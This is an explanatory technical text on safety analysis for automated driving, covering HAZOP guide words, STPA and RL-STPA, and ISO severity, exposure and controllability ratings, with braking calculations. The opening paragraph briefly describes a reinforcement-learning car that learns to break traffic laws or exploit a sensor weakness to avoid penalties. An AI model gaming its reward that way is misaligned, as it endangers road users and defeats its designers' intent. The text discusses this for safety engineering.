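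Another difference arises with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and training favours those that earn a high numerical reward. If the developers define the reward badly, the car may learn to break traffic laws to arrive sooner. It may also learn to exploit a weakness in its sensors to avoid the penalty for driving too close to other cars. An analyst who applies "less" to the safe distance would find that the car may drive too close, but might assume that this happens occasionally, when a sensor misreads the distance, whereas this car could do it on every trip. Salay and colleagues trace such behaviour to faults in the reward and conclude that existing safety methods can deal with it.

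They are less satisfied with how those methods treat the driver. People may trust a learned assistant too much and stop watching the road, which engineers can treat as foreseeable misuse. But drivers who rely on automation for a long time may lose some of their skill and respond badly when they need to intervene. This involves neither a malfunction nor misuse. Good programmed automation could have the same effect, but learning can increase it by making assistants more capable, which gives drivers less practice at correcting them.

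Engineers can look for causes by applying similar guide words to the detector's output and its training process. These analyses differ much more between learned and programmed components.

### Behaviour that is dangerous as specified

A search for deviations takes for granted that the car is safe when it does exactly what its designers intended. A SOTIF analysis has to check this too, and Czarnecki and Kuwajima do so before they consider any deviation. In their example, a car is travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) towards a stationary vehicle 117.5 metres ahead, and it should stop 5 metres short. If $v$ is its speed and $d$ the remaining distance in metres, the braking it needs is

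$$a = \frac{v^2}{2(d-5)}$$

At the start this is $15^2/(2 \times 112.5) = 1$ metre per second squared, which is comfortable braking. A car that keeps braking at this rate stops where it should, so the specified behaviour is safe in this situation.

A braking policy that is safe in one situation may not be safe in another. The car in the example can brake at no more than 8 metres per second squared and needs about 14 metres to stop from its initial speed. If a stationary vehicle just past a blind bend comes into view 10 metres ahead, the car will hit it even if it follows the policy perfectly. Analysts who consider only too little, too much or late braking would not find this hazard, because the car brakes exactly as specified. The designers have to change the specification, for instance by making the car slow down before blind bends.

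The danger can also come from several vehicles that each behave as intended. In its 2019 text, ISO describes a line of cars that all use adaptive cruise control. Each car responds to the one in front after a delay in its control loop. If the delays are long, the changes in speed grow from car to car in an "accordion effect", until one of the systems cannot brake hard enough and its driver has to intervene. A team has to ask what happens when many cars have the same function, because it could try every guide word on a single car and find nothing if the delay is within the specification. ISO adds that engineers might need to analyse the effect even if they consider the situation controllable by the driver.

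### Foreseeable misuse

People can also use a system in ways that its manufacturer did not intend. ISO offers a separate set of guide words for this, which follows the steps by which a person recognises a situation, judges it and acts:

| Step | Guide word | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Does not understand | The function is too complicated to operate correctly |
| | Recognises falsely | Too much information leads the driver to misread the situation |
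| Judgement | Misjudges | The driver has a wrong impression of what the system does |
| Action | Slips | A distracted driver makes a mistake |
| | Intends | The driver leaves the seat |
| | Is unable | The driver is asleep |

Analysts combine each guide word with a person, such as the driver or a passenger, and with an interaction between that person and the car. The interaction may be how the person operates the system, how the car moves, or a warning. Analysts also consider the road and the weather.

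ISO works through one combination, applying the guide words "does not understand" to a warning. A car driving itself on a highway loses track of the lane boundary, starts to leave the lane and warns the driver to take over. The driver does not know what the warning means and does nothing, so the car leaves its lane. With "is unable" instead, the driver might be asleep. The car moves in the same way in both cases, but the remedies differ. A clearer warning would help the confused driver, while the sleeping driver needs a system that monitors attention and acts early.

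The word "intends" leaves open how much deliberate behaviour engineers must allow for. In *Safety of the Intended Functionality of Lane-Centering and Lane-Changing Maneuvers*, Becker, Brewer and Yount (2020) analysed a generic Level 3 highway system, in which the car drives itself but the driver must be ready to take over. They identified 22 potential triggering events related to foreseeable misuse. The experts they interviewed excluded intentional abuse, such as deliberately ignoring a request to take over or fixing an object to the steering wheel to fool a sensor. ISO excludes deliberate alterations to the system, but gives a driver leaving the seat as an example of misuse. It is therefore unclear whether engineers must allow for a driver who hears the warning and chooses to ignore it. A manufacturer that leaves this case out should at least record the decision.

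Misuse can change the result of the analysis considerably. NHTSA's lane-centring study, which covers only electronic malfunctions, put all five vehicle-level hazards in the highest risk class of ISO 26262 for Level 2 systems that may let the driver's attention lapse. It put some of these hazards in lower classes for Level 2 systems that keep the driver engaged.

### What the guide words cannot supply

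Guide words help experts think of possibilities, but the experts must supply the knowledge of what happens on the road. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026), which uses an adapted form of HAZOP, concludes that the results depend on how creatively analysts apply the words. Adding more words does not easily solve this. *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016) warns that the number of combinations can explode and that analysts have no systematic way to adapt the words to a new field.

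Two teams can therefore reach different results from the same deviation. For hard braking, Czarnecki and Kuwajima list only a collision from behind. Graubohm and colleagues analysed a scenario in which a pedestrian steps out from a hidden spot and waits at the centre line while a driverless car slows down, moves to the far side of its lane and passes. They listed rapid braking as a hazard to the car's passengers. Even when the road behind the car is empty, hard braking can make somebody inside fall or hit their head. The team also considered that the car might fail to move aside for the pedestrian, but listed no separate hazard for this. Another team might well have listed one, and Graubohm and colleagues accept that experts can misjudge or omit hazards.

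Accident records can supply some of the missing situations. Becker and colleagues used HAZOP together with a method that models who controls what, and arrived at four hazards:

- the car leaves its lane or the road;
- it changes into a space that is occupied or obstructed;
- it stops partway through a lane change;
- it interferes with a more important safety system.

To find situations and triggering events, Becker and colleagues drew on the categories in a US database of fatal crashes and compiled 210 variables. While considering one category, erratic driving, they noticed a weakness in a common design. When lane markings are missing, some systems follow the vehicle ahead, so the car may swerve if that vehicle does. They intend the variables to prompt ideas and do not regard the list as complete. The experts they interviewed thought developers were unlikely ever to identify every unknown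 hazardous scenario.

AI agents can now fill in the tables. In *ChemE-as-Code* (2026), their HAZOP study of an ammonia plant listed 67 deviations, 72 scenarios and 46 recommended actions. No HAZOP team has met to review the study, so every entry still has the status "proposed" and nobody has accepted any of the 104 risk ratings, 15 of which are "very high".

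## Finding hazardous behaviour by modelling who controls what

Guide words help a team find what can go wrong with one behaviour at a time. They help less when an accident comes from several parts that each work properly but interact dangerously. Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) with such accidents in mind. In STPA, analysts draw a diagram of who or what gives commands and what information those commands depend on, then work out when a command would be dangerous.

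The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander. Sensors in its legs were meant to detect the landing so that the software could shut down the engines at once. When the legs unfolded during the descent, they vibrated, the sensors produced a brief signal, and the software shut down the engines 40 metres above the ground. The sensors stayed within their specification, and the software met its requirements, which did not mention the false signal. In SOTIF terms, the unfolding of the legs triggered a specification insufficiency.

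### From losses to unsafe commands

For example, a car might allow its driver to let go of the wheel on some motorways but require them to keep watching the road. A learned lane detector finds the lane lines in the camera image, and a programmed lane-keeping controller steers the car between them.

The analysts first name the losses they want to prevent. A loss can involve anything the people concerned value, including property or a company's reputation, so the term is broader than "harm" in the car standards. For this car, the loss is death or injury. The analysts then name the hazards, such as "the car leaves its lane unintentionally". In STPA, a hazard is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss in the worst surroundings. Leveson and Thomas advise keeping the list to about seven to ten hazards and turning each one into a constraint. Here, the constraint is that the car must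 stay in its lane unless the driver intends to leave it.

STPA is of little help in finding these hazards. In *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse*, Graubohm, Loba and colleagues (2023) point out that analysts have to write the hazards down at the start, although several publications on automated driving present STPA as a way of identifying them. STPA mainly helps analysts work out how a known hazard could come about, so a team still needs HAZOP or another method to produce the initial list.

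In the second step, the analysts draw the control structure, with the driver at the top, the lane-keeping controller in the middle, and the moving car at the bottom. Downward arrows are commands. The driver switches the system on or takes over the steering, and the controller sends steering commands. Upward arrows are feedback. The lane detector's output goes to the controller, and a dashboard light shows the driver when hands-off driving is available. The driver also sees the road directly.

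Each controller has a control algorithm, which determines its commands, and a process model, which represents the current situation. The lane-keeping controller's process model includes the car's position between the lines. To decide what feedback a controller needs, the analysts go through its responsibilities and ask what information each one requires. This can reveal a missing arrow before anyone has built the system. An arrow means only that the designers intend to provide a command or feedback, so the analysts do not assume that the command takes effect or that the feedback is accurate.

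The third step is to find unsafe control actions, which are commands, or missing commands, that lead to a hazard in a particular context. STPA has four types, which work much like guide words:

| Type | Example for the lane-keeping controller |
|---|---|
| Not given | It does not steer back when the car is drifting over the line |
| Given wrongly | It steers left when the car is in the middle of its lane |
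| Too early or too late | It steers back only after the car has entered the next lane |
| Too long or too short | It keeps steering after the car is back in the middle, and the car crosses the opposite line |

The context matters because steering left is dangerous only in some situations. The analysts also examine the driver's actions, such as letting go of the wheel where the car cannot follow the lines, or taking over too late.

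### Building loss scenarios

The last step is to explain how each unsafe control action could happen, and how a safe command could still end badly. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, sorts these explanations, called loss scenarios, into four classes. For the command to steer left from the middle of the lane, they could look like this:

| Class | What happens | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
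| Unsafe controller behaviour | The detector reports the lines correctly, but the controller steers left | The program gives priority to following the vehicle ahead |
| Unsafe feedback | The car is in the middle, but the detector's output places it too far right | The detector mistakes a groove in the road for the line |
| Unsafe execution | The controller sends no command to steer left, but the steering receives one | An earlier command arrives late |
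| Unsafe process behaviour | The steering receives no command, but the car moves left | A strong crosswind |

For every class, Thomas requires analysts to consider causes with and without a failure. The causes without a failure matter most for SOTIF.

Suppose workers have moved the lanes on a stretch of motorway. They ground off the old line, which left a groove, and painted a new line beside it. On a wet morning, the groove shines more brightly than the paint, and the detector marks the groove as the edge of the lane with high confidence. The detector still meets its specification, which allows a small share of errors averaged over all roads. The controller steers to the middle of the lane the detector has marked, as its programmers intended. The dashboard light stays on because the designers linked it to the detector's confidence, so the driver has let go of the wheel, as the system allows,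 but is watching the road. When the car follows the groove towards the next lane, the driver needs a moment to take the wheel, and the car hits a vehicle alongside.

The control structure shows that the steering and the dashboard light both depend on the same detector, so the driver may be too late to correct a wrong line. Analysts who examined the detector alone might have accepted an occasional wrong line because they expected the driver to correct it. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* describes the same weakness in hands-off driving. If the perception system wrongly judges that conditions, including the quality of the lane boundaries, are suitable, drivers may let go when they still need to steer. The paper proposes checking the conditions with different kinds of sensing. In the motorway example, an up-to-date map of roadworks might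 have switched the light off.

### A learned component as feedback or as controller

The lane detector sits on a feedback arrow, so the analysts can list every unsafe steering command without knowing how the detector works. They consider it in the unsafe-feedback scenarios, each of which pairs a true situation with an output that misrepresents it. For example, the car is in the middle of its lane, but the detector reports a boundary one metre too far left. These scenarios let the analysts pick out the dangerous errors from the many that a detector could make. To find out when the detector makes them, the analysts must test it and study its data.

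If the developers replace the detector and the controller with a single end-to-end network, that network, a learned policy, becomes the controller in the diagram. The accident at the roadworks then belongs to a different class. The camera image shows the new line, so the feedback is adequate, and the unsafe decision arises inside the controller. Thomas tells analysts to look for the reason for such a decision in the controller's responsibilities, process model and decision rules, but a network has no written version of any of these.

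Developers can limit the problem by adding a second controller. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) analyses a neural-network autopilot that flies an uncrewed aircraft in formation with a crewed one. A separate system guards against collisions and keeps the aircraft within a permitted area. Analysts can ask when that system might intervene too late, even if nobody can explain the network's decisions.

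Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023) extend the diagram of who controls what in *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*. Their method, DeepSTPA, adds control loops for the development process, where a model's errors may originate, and models the functions of the network's individual layers. They tried it on an emergency-braking system. A single extension is unlikely to suit every model. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) argues that the same step of the analysis can require different work for a simple linear model, a reinforcement-learning agent and a generative model.

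### From scenarios to measurable properties and triggering conditions

A loss scenario is useful to the developers of a perception model only if they can turn it into something to measure. Patel and colleagues describe an STPA-based method by Celik and colleagues that derives safety requirements for learned perception components and links them to properties of the component, such as its performance. The requirements also address the triggering conditions that expose the component's limits. For the lane detector, a testable requirement might limit the error in the reported position of a line on wet roads with old markings, rather than just require the component to "detect the lane reliably".

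Deriving requirements from scenarios still takes judgement. In *A Case Study on defining traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, Shahbeigi Roudposhti, Hawkins and Burton (2025) count specifying such requirements systematically among the most significant challenges in assuring the safety of machine learning.

ISO 21448 suggests STPA as one of many ways to search for triggering conditions. Graubohm and colleagues tested this use in their 2023 study, on a Level 4 vehicle that a person can also steer remotely. They chose a single hazard, coming too close to a pedestrian, and two hazardous behaviours that could cause it: the car does not brake to a stop, or it leaves its lane towards the pedestrian. The analysis then grew quickly:

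| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Unsafe control actions | 14, of which the team analysed 12 and set aside 2 that involved errors by the remote driver |
| Loss scenarios | 103 |
| Scenarios relevant to SOTIF | 55; most of the others involved faults in control units or communication networks |
| Triggering conditions | 18 |

In one scenario, the car reacts too late to a person because its perception system supplies false information. The team recorded a low sun as a possible triggering condition. The functional insufficiency linking the two is that the sun can blind the sensors and the perception system may not be robust enough to cope. Some triggering conditions were linked to more than 40 scenarios, and some scenarios had as many as 14 possible triggering conditions. The total of 18 triggering conditions depends partly on how finely the team divided the weather. ISO suggests separate entries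 for rain, sleet, hail, fog and several kinds of snow, but the team used only a few broad categories.

Graubohm and colleagues added a fifth step to STPA to derive triggering conditions, because they found the handbook's instructions for loss scenarios too vague for this purpose. They also criticise the worked example in ISO 21448, which ends with a list of "causal factors" that does not separate triggering conditions from insufficiencies. The example also equates unsafe control actions with hazardous behaviour. In their view, an unsafe control action is an error in what a controller sends to another part, not the resulting movement of the car.

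The analysis was most sensitive to omissions from the list of hazardous behaviours. If the team had forgotten that the car could leave its lane, they would also have missed every command that could cause this and every scenario behind those commands. STPA has no step that would catch the omission.

### RL-STPA: analysing a policy with no written logic

Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026), in *RL-STPA*, adapt the method to policies trained by reinforcement learning. Training looks for the policy $\pi^*$ that earns the highest expected total reward:

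$$\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi \; E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t \,\middle|\, \pi\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at time step $t$, and $\gamma$ is a factor that makes later rewards count for less. Because the resulting network has no separate modules for navigation or obstacle avoidance, analysts cannot draw the usual control structure inside it. Examining every possible action in every possible state would take far too much computing.

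Senczyszyn and colleagues therefore divide the mission instead of the network. They train the policy on the whole task, then test it on each phase in isolation. Analysts can find the phases by splitting the mission in time, by grouping states in which the network shows similar activation patterns, or by asking experts. They then write unsafe control actions of the four usual types for each phase. Since the network issues no command called "avoid the obstacle", they treat the whole manoeuvre as a single command.

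The analysts then run experiments instead of searching the control structure for causes. They vary the conditions in steps across a grid and watch for dangerous flights. The proposed grid includes sensor noise, a view up to half blocked, delayed sensor data, slow motors, fog, moving obstacles and wind of up to 40 miles per hour. The analysts use the results to derive limits on where the policy may operate, or changes to its reward and training. After retraining, they repeat the analysis.

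The team tried the method on a simulated delivery drone in a forest, modelled on a small quadcopter called the Crazyflie 2.0. The drone had to stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles and deliver its package within half a metre of the target. After 20 million training steps, the team divided the mission into take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and descent and landing. It reports results only for obstacle avoidance, and only for changes in wind and in the arrangement of trees. With a single tree in the way, the drone got past as follows:

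| Wind (metres per second) | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 2.25 | 100% |
| 4.5 | 95% |
| 9 | 55% |
| 18 | 40% |

The rate was 90% with a cluster of three trees and no wind. The team attributes the failures mainly to avoidance manoeuvres that were too weak among the three trees and either too weak or too strong in the wind.

In the easiest test, with one tree and no wind, the drone succeeded on all 20 flights but came closer to the tree than the permitted minimum of 0.25 metres. The success rate alone would not have revealed this problem. The team found it because they had listed insufficient separation as a hazard in the STPA part of the method and therefore measured it.

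Senczyszyn and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the policy is safe to deploy in conditions close to those of its basic training, with obstacles of unchanged size and wind of up to 4.5 metres per second. Their results do not support this, because the drone broke the separation rule even without wind and failed on one flight in 20 in wind of 4.5 metres per second. The samples are also small. Even when all 20 flights succeed, the true failure rate could be as high as about 14% at 95% confidence, since $1 - 0.05^{1/20} \approx 0.14$.

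The team then added training stages with increasing wind and a penalty for flying too close to obstacles, but does not report whether either change helped. It also acknowledges that experts must choose the phases by hand, that the tests show correlations rather than the reasons for the network's decisions, and that a grid can miss rare cases. A real drone may also fail in ways that the simulator cannot reproduce. RL-STPA therefore gives developers an organised way to test a policy, but it does not replace the network's missing decision logic.

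### The case against STPA

Critics object to the effort STPA takes. Graubohm and colleagues derived 103 scenarios from one hazard and two behaviours, and they leave open whether the method can scale to a complete vehicle. Elsewhere, lists of unsafe control actions have grown long enough that researchers have looked for ways to rank them, as in *A Structured Framework for Prioritizing Unsafe Control Actions in STPA* (2025), a case study on electric aircraft that take off vertically. Leveson and Thomas reply that, in evaluations, STPA was much less costly than the traditional methods and found every cause they found, plus many more. However, Leveson and Thomas developed the method themselves, and for evidence they refer readers to presentations at MIT's own workshops. They also recommend starting with a coarse diagram and adding detail only where the analysis needs it, which should keep the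 early lists short.

The method also depends on the analyst. According to Graubohm and colleagues, Zhu and colleagues complain that STPA gives too little guidance on drawing the control structure and is not systematic enough about deriving scenarios, so the work becomes brainstorming that depends on chance. Graubohm and colleagues confirm both gaps but think they only make the method harder to use, because each step still directs the search towards the causes of a specific hazard and the result does not rest solely on what individual experts happen to remember. They concede that nobody has a satisfactory way to check how thorough an analysis was.

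Thomas developed the four classes in response to a similar complaint, that the scenario step "feels ad-hoc". Thomas reports that the classes exposed overlooked scenarios in every application so far and made the results depend less on who does the analysis. They add rules, so the method takes longer to teach, and it is unclear whether the analysis also takes longer. The new scenarios are good evidence that the classes help a team to find more scenarios, but weaker evidence that they make results more consistent. Testing consistency would require several teams to analyse the same system independently and compare their results.

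Another objection is that STPA produces no probabilities. It considers the worst case, so a scenario that might occur once in a century appears in the same list as one that might occur every week. Leveson and Thomas leave probabilities out deliberately. Calculating the probability of a chain of failures requires each failure to be random, and they argue that software and people do not fail randomly. Thomas illustrates the danger of such calculations with an imagined assessment of the Mars lander, in which the software can go wrong only if three sensors fail together, with a probability of one in a billion. That figure would be irrelevant to a crash in which no sensor failed.

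This reply works better for programmed software than for a learned detector. A detector may always give the same output for the same image, but the images vary, and developers can measure how often it misses a line in a representative sample of wet roads. SOTIF also requires a judgement about whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and a list of scenarios is not enough to make that judgement. Some researchers therefore quantify the risk. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) combines STPA with a conventional risk assessment, so that each unsafe control action is linked to a set of hazards, losses and risk measures.

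## Working out the harm: severity, exposure and controllability

Once a team has a list of hazardous events, it has to work out how serious each one is. That depends on how badly the event could hurt people, how often the dangerous situation arises, and whether anybody could still prevent the harm. ISO 26262 grades these as severity, exposure and controllability, and SOTIF engineers borrow its classes:

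| Class | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | So unlikely that engineers can disregard it | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light and moderate injuries | Very low probability | Simply controllable |
| 2 | Severe and life-threatening injuries, survival probable | Low probability | Normally controllable |
| 3 | Life-threatening injuries, survival uncertain | Medium probability | Difficult to control or uncontrollable |
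| 4 | – | High probability | – |

A higher controllability rating means less control, so C3 means that people have the least control. Exposure describes the situation, not the error. For needless braking, it is how often another vehicle follows close behind, regardless of the car's false-alarm rate.

Under ISO 26262, engineers combine the three classes into an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D, which determines how rigorously they must guard against malfunctions. Some combinations are instead labelled "quality management" (QM), meaning a company's ordinary quality processes are enough. If no class is zero, the standard's table is equivalent to adding the three numbers. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and 6 or less gives QM. An event rated S3, E4 and C3 is ASIL D. If people could normally control it, it would be rated C2 and the level would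 drop to ASIL C.

Under ISO's 2019 text, SOTIF engineers do not assign an ASIL to a hazard, though they can use the severity, exposure and controllability classes to adjust how much validation they do. An ASIL sets how much effort developers should put into avoiding and controlling faults, but a detector that misses trucks when the sun is behind them may have no fault in that sense.

In an example from ISO, an emergency-braking system brakes needlessly on a highway and the vehicle behind hits the car. Severity is above zero if the impact is fast enough to injure somebody. Controllability is above zero because the driver behind might not be able to brake in time. The person who must control the event may therefore be in another vehicle. Engineers can also assume that the people involved react late or not at all.

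### Which hazards need further analysis

Under the 2019 text, analysis of a hazard continues only if severity and controllability are both above zero, meaning that the hazard can cause harm and people cannot generally control it. The 2022 edition has the same test, according to Czarnecki and Kuwajima. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) also describes the test this way, and adds that a behaviour needs no further analysis only if every hazard it could cause is either harmless or controllable.

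The test leaves out exposure. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) calls this a regression from the ASIL scheme, since engineers check only whether severity and controllability are zero. The criticism is fair if a team wants to rank its hazards, because the test treats a broken finger and a death alike. As a filter, however, the test is cautious, since it never drops a hazard merely because the situation is rare. Exposure can still count later. When engineers set a target for needless braking, for instance, the 2019 text lets them consider how often another vehicle is behind.

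*SAFARI* (2026), a benchmark of language models on hazard analysis, found that the models often misjudge controllability, especially when it depends on a combination of the vehicle's motion, the surroundings, other traffic and the available reaction time. Under ISO 26262, one such error can change the ASIL. In a SOTIF analysis, rating a C1 event as C0 removes the hazard from consideration.

### How long braking can stop before the car crashes

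To rate severity, engineers need to know the car's speed at impact. Czarnecki and Kuwajima calculate this for the same scenario as before, in which a car travelling at 15 metres per second is 117.5 metres from a stationary vehicle. Comfortable braking is 1 metre per second squared and maximum braking is 8 metres per second squared.

A car that brakes at a constant rate $a$ from speed $v$ stops after $v/a$ seconds. Its average speed in that time is $v/2$, so it covers

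$$\frac{v}{2}\cdot\frac{v}{a} = \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

At 15 metres per second and comfortable braking, the stopping distance is 112.5 metres, which leaves the intended gap of 5 metres. Setting the stopping distance equal to the $d-5$ metres available at a distance of $d$ metres gives the earlier formula for the required braking, $v^2/(2(d-5))$.

The car keeps recalculating this value and brakes accordingly. Suppose its detector loses the stationary vehicle for a moment. In the model, the car accelerates at 1 metre per second squared until it is back at 15 metres per second, then holds that speed. When braking resumes, the car is closer to the vehicle and moving faster than if it had kept braking, so it has to brake harder. It can compensate if braking at 8 metres per second squared still stops it before it reaches the vehicle.

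The effect of a braking failure depends heavily on when it happens. If the car fails to brake for the first two seconds, it travels another 30 metres at 15 metres per second and then has to brake at about 1.4 metres per second squared, which is still gentle. The same two-second failure near the end of the manoeuvre can cause a collision.

Czarnecki and Kuwajima give the shortest dangerous interruption without deriving it, but the derivation is short. Suppose that the car has slowed to speed $v$ when the interruption begins. It is then $5 + v^2/2$ metres from the vehicle. During an interruption of $\tau$ seconds, it speeds up to $w = v + \tau$ and covers $(w^2 - v^2)/2$ metres. (The comfortable braking and the acceleration both equal 1, so neither appears in these formulas.) At full braking it then needs $w^2/16$ metres to stop. It just touches the vehicle if that is exactly the distance left:

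$$5 + \frac{v^2}{2} - \frac{w^2 - v^2}{2} = \frac{w^2}{16} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \tau = \frac{4}{3}\sqrt{v^2+5} - v$$

$\tau$ is smallest, at 1.97 seconds, when the car has slowed to about 2.5 metres per second and is 8.2 metres away. The car then speeds up to 4.5 metres per second and covers 6.9 metres, leaving 1.3 metres, which is just enough to stop at full braking.

This figure also helps in assessing controllability. If a driver brakes fully before the 1.97 seconds are over, the car stops in time even in this worst case. A driver who is watching the road might manage that, but one who first has to look up and find the pedal might not.

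### From impact speed to severity

Czarnecki and Kuwajima convert impact speed into severity with a statistical model of injuries to belted people in the front seats of the car that runs into the other vehicle. Longer interruptions can cause faster collisions:

| Worst severity | Impact speed (metres per second) | Total interruption (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| No contact | – | Less than 1.97 |
| S0 | 0 to 5.3 | 1.97 to 2.29 |
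| S1 | Above 5.3, up to 7.8 | Above 2.29, up to 2.76 |
| S2 | Above 7.8, up to 10.3 | Above 2.76, up to 3.57 |
| S3 | Above 10.3, up to 15 | Above 3.57, up to 7.83 |

The last figure, 7.83 seconds, is the time the car takes to reach the stationary vehicle if it never brakes.

The limit of 3.57 seconds appears to be wrong. In the shortest interruptions that lead to impacts at 7.8 or 10.3 metres per second, the car hits the vehicle while still accelerating. The impact speed $u$ is then given by $u^2 = 2v^2 + 10$, and the interruption lasts $u - v$ seconds. For 7.8 metres per second this gives 2.76 seconds, as in the table, but for 10.3 it gives 3.37. An S3 collision therefore becomes possible 0.2 seconds earlier than the published limit.

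Braking can also be interrupted more than once. In another of Czarnecki and Kuwajima's examples, a first interruption of 1.9 seconds raises the required braking from 1 to 2 metres per second squared. After a second interruption of 2.1 seconds, the car cannot stop in time even at full braking and hits the vehicle at 6 metres per second. A single interruption of only 2.39 seconds can have the same result. According to Czarnecki and Kuwajima, a single interruption can always cause a faster impact than several with the same total length, so engineers need to examine only the single interruption at its worst moment.

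Engineers can then describe the hazardous behaviour as a count. If a program divides the 15 seconds of normal braking into 150 steps, no collision can occur as long as braking is interrupted in fewer than 19 of them, whichever ones they are. They later translate such a limit on the car's behaviour into a limit on the detector's errors.

Braking too gently is much less dangerous in this scenario. If the car always brakes 14% less than it should, it overshoots its stopping point by less than 2.5 centimetres, because it keeps recalculating the braking it needs and brakes harder as it gets closer. Even at half the required braking, it overshoots by less than 2 metres, which leaves 3 metres to the other vehicle. Two deviations that looked equally serious in the list of hazards can therefore differ greatly in severity.

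### Where the limits are cautious and where they are not

The table gives the worst collision that an interruption of a given length could cause. The two interruptions in the example add up to 4 seconds, which is S3 in the table, although the actual impact at 6 metres per second is only S1. Using the worst case makes the limits easy to apply but can lead engineers to demand more of a detector than safety requires.

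Two other assumptions make the limits stricter. The model assumes the car accelerates as hard as its speed control allows throughout the interruption, though a real car may respond more slowly. It also assumes the occupants' change in speed equals the full impact speed. If the two vehicles have the same mass, the change is only about half the impact speed. It is close to the full impact speed when the car hits something much heavier, so this assumption adds almost no safety margin for the recovery truck on the motorway.

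Czarnecki and Kuwajima checked the method with real self-driving software in a detailed simulator. They first fitted the model to that software and its test car, including the reaction delays. They then used it to predict that the car would be safe if its detector missed the stationary vehicle in up to 16 consecutive frames. They ran the simulation 100 times for each number of missed frames. The car never crashed with 23 missed frames, crashed in 17% of runs with 24, and crashed every time with 27. The prediction was conservative, mainly because the simulated car accelerated less than the model assumed. However, 100 runs without a crash are compatible with a true crash rate of up to 3%, at 95% confidence.

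Other simplifications make the published limits too high. The limits leave out the time the software and brakes need to react once the detector finds the vehicle again. If that takes half a second, contact becomes possible after an interruption of about 1.5 seconds. The limits also assume that the tyres always have enough grip for braking at 8 metres per second squared. On a slippery road where the car can brake at only 4 metres per second squared, the same calculation gives a limit of 1.73 seconds.

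The severity classes are also too low for some of the people involved, because the injury model covers only belted front-seat occupants of the moving car. It doesn't cover a passenger who unbuckles while the car is driving itself, which ISO gives as an example of indirect misuse. Nor does it cover people outside the car. A mechanic standing behind the recovery truck could die in a collision rated S0 in the table. A team would have to assess that case as a separate hazardous event, with its own link between speed and injury.

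Czarnecki and Kuwajima modelled other cases the same way, including a slower vehicle merging in front, a car accelerating while waiting behind another, and a car failing to give way at a junction. They leave steering errors to future research.

### How often the hazardous event happens

Risk combines the severity of harm with its probability. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) says this probability depends on how often the source of the hazard appears, how long the vehicle spends in situations where it could do harm, and how likely people are to control the event.

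Czarnecki and Kuwajima express the first two as a product:

$$P(\text{behaviour and situation}) = P(\text{behaviour} \mid \text{situation}) \times P(\text{situation})$$

The second factor corresponds to exposure. The first is the probability that the car behaves hazardously, given that it is in the situation.

The following figures are invented. Suppose that a car approaches a stationary vehicle in its lane on one trip in 500, and that its braking stops for at least 1.97 seconds in one such approach in 10,000. The probability per trip is

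$$\frac{1}{10{,}000} \times \frac{1}{500} = 2 \times 10^{-7}$$

or one trip in five million. This sounds reassuring, but 100,000 such cars that each make two trips a day would produce such an event every 25 days. If one in ten of these interruptions lasts longer than 2.76 seconds, a collision of class S2 or worse becomes possible every 250 days. Drivers who brake in time would make actual collisions rarer still.

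Engineers have to measure the first factor in the situation itself. If they divide all the interruptions by all the car's driving, the result may be far too low, because a detector can work well in moving traffic but badly on stationary vehicles.

A team has to count each circumstance only once. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* treats rain as making insufficient braking more likely without changing the consequences of the resulting collision, which keeps the list of situations short. Czarnecki and Kuwajima make road friction part of the situation. Either choice can work, but a team that mixes them might count the slippery road twice or leave it out.

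### Hazards in components with no integrity level

A perception component in a driver-assistance system often has only a QM rating, because the driver is there to correct its mistakes. Abbaspour and colleagues, in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, argue that some engineers wrongly conclude from this rating that the component cannot cause a SOTIF hazard.

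Their example is a car that allows hands-off driving only on motorways. The car is on a similar road beside a motorway, and its perception system wrongly places it on the motorway. The car offers hands-off driving and the driver accepts. It then calculates a wrong path, leaves its lane and hits another vehicle or an object.

Abbaspour and colleagues rate this event S2 and C2 in both analyses. In the functional safety analysis, exposure is E2, so the sum is 6 and the result is QM. That analysis requires no safe state, on the grounds that the driver is responsible for using the function only where it is allowed. In the SOTIF analysis, severity and controllability are both above zero, so the engineers must assess the remaining risk.

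The general argument holds without this example. The ASIL table has 36 combinations of classes above zero, and half of them are QM. All 36 pass the SOTIF test. The QM combinations include events that could kill somebody but are rare or easy to control. A QM rating therefore shows that a malfunction needs no special safety measures under ISO 26262, but it does not show whether the function is good enough when it works as designed.

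The hands-off case is weaker evidence that such a component is dangerous in practice, because Abbaspour and colleagues assume that the remaining risk is too high and do not estimate it. They also point out that drivers may not know which conditions hands-off driving requires, which makes the C2 rating questionable. With a C3 rating, the sum would be 7 and the functional safety analysis itself would give ASIL A.

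Abbaspour and colleagues also describe the SOTIF test inconsistently. Their main text says the analysis continues if severity or controllability is above zero, but their table for the hands-off case requires both to be. The table is right, since the 2019 text and both accounts of the 2022 edition support "and". If "or" were correct, engineers would have to keep analysing behaviour that nobody can control but that hurts nobody, such as stopping slightly further back than intended. The mistake does not affect the hands-off case, which meets both conditions.

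The same paper contains a similar error that could mislead a team. It suggests that no integrity level applies when either severity or controllability is in class 1. This is true only when both are in class 1. For example, an event rated S3, E4 and C1 is ASIL B.

### Controllability when nobody is driving

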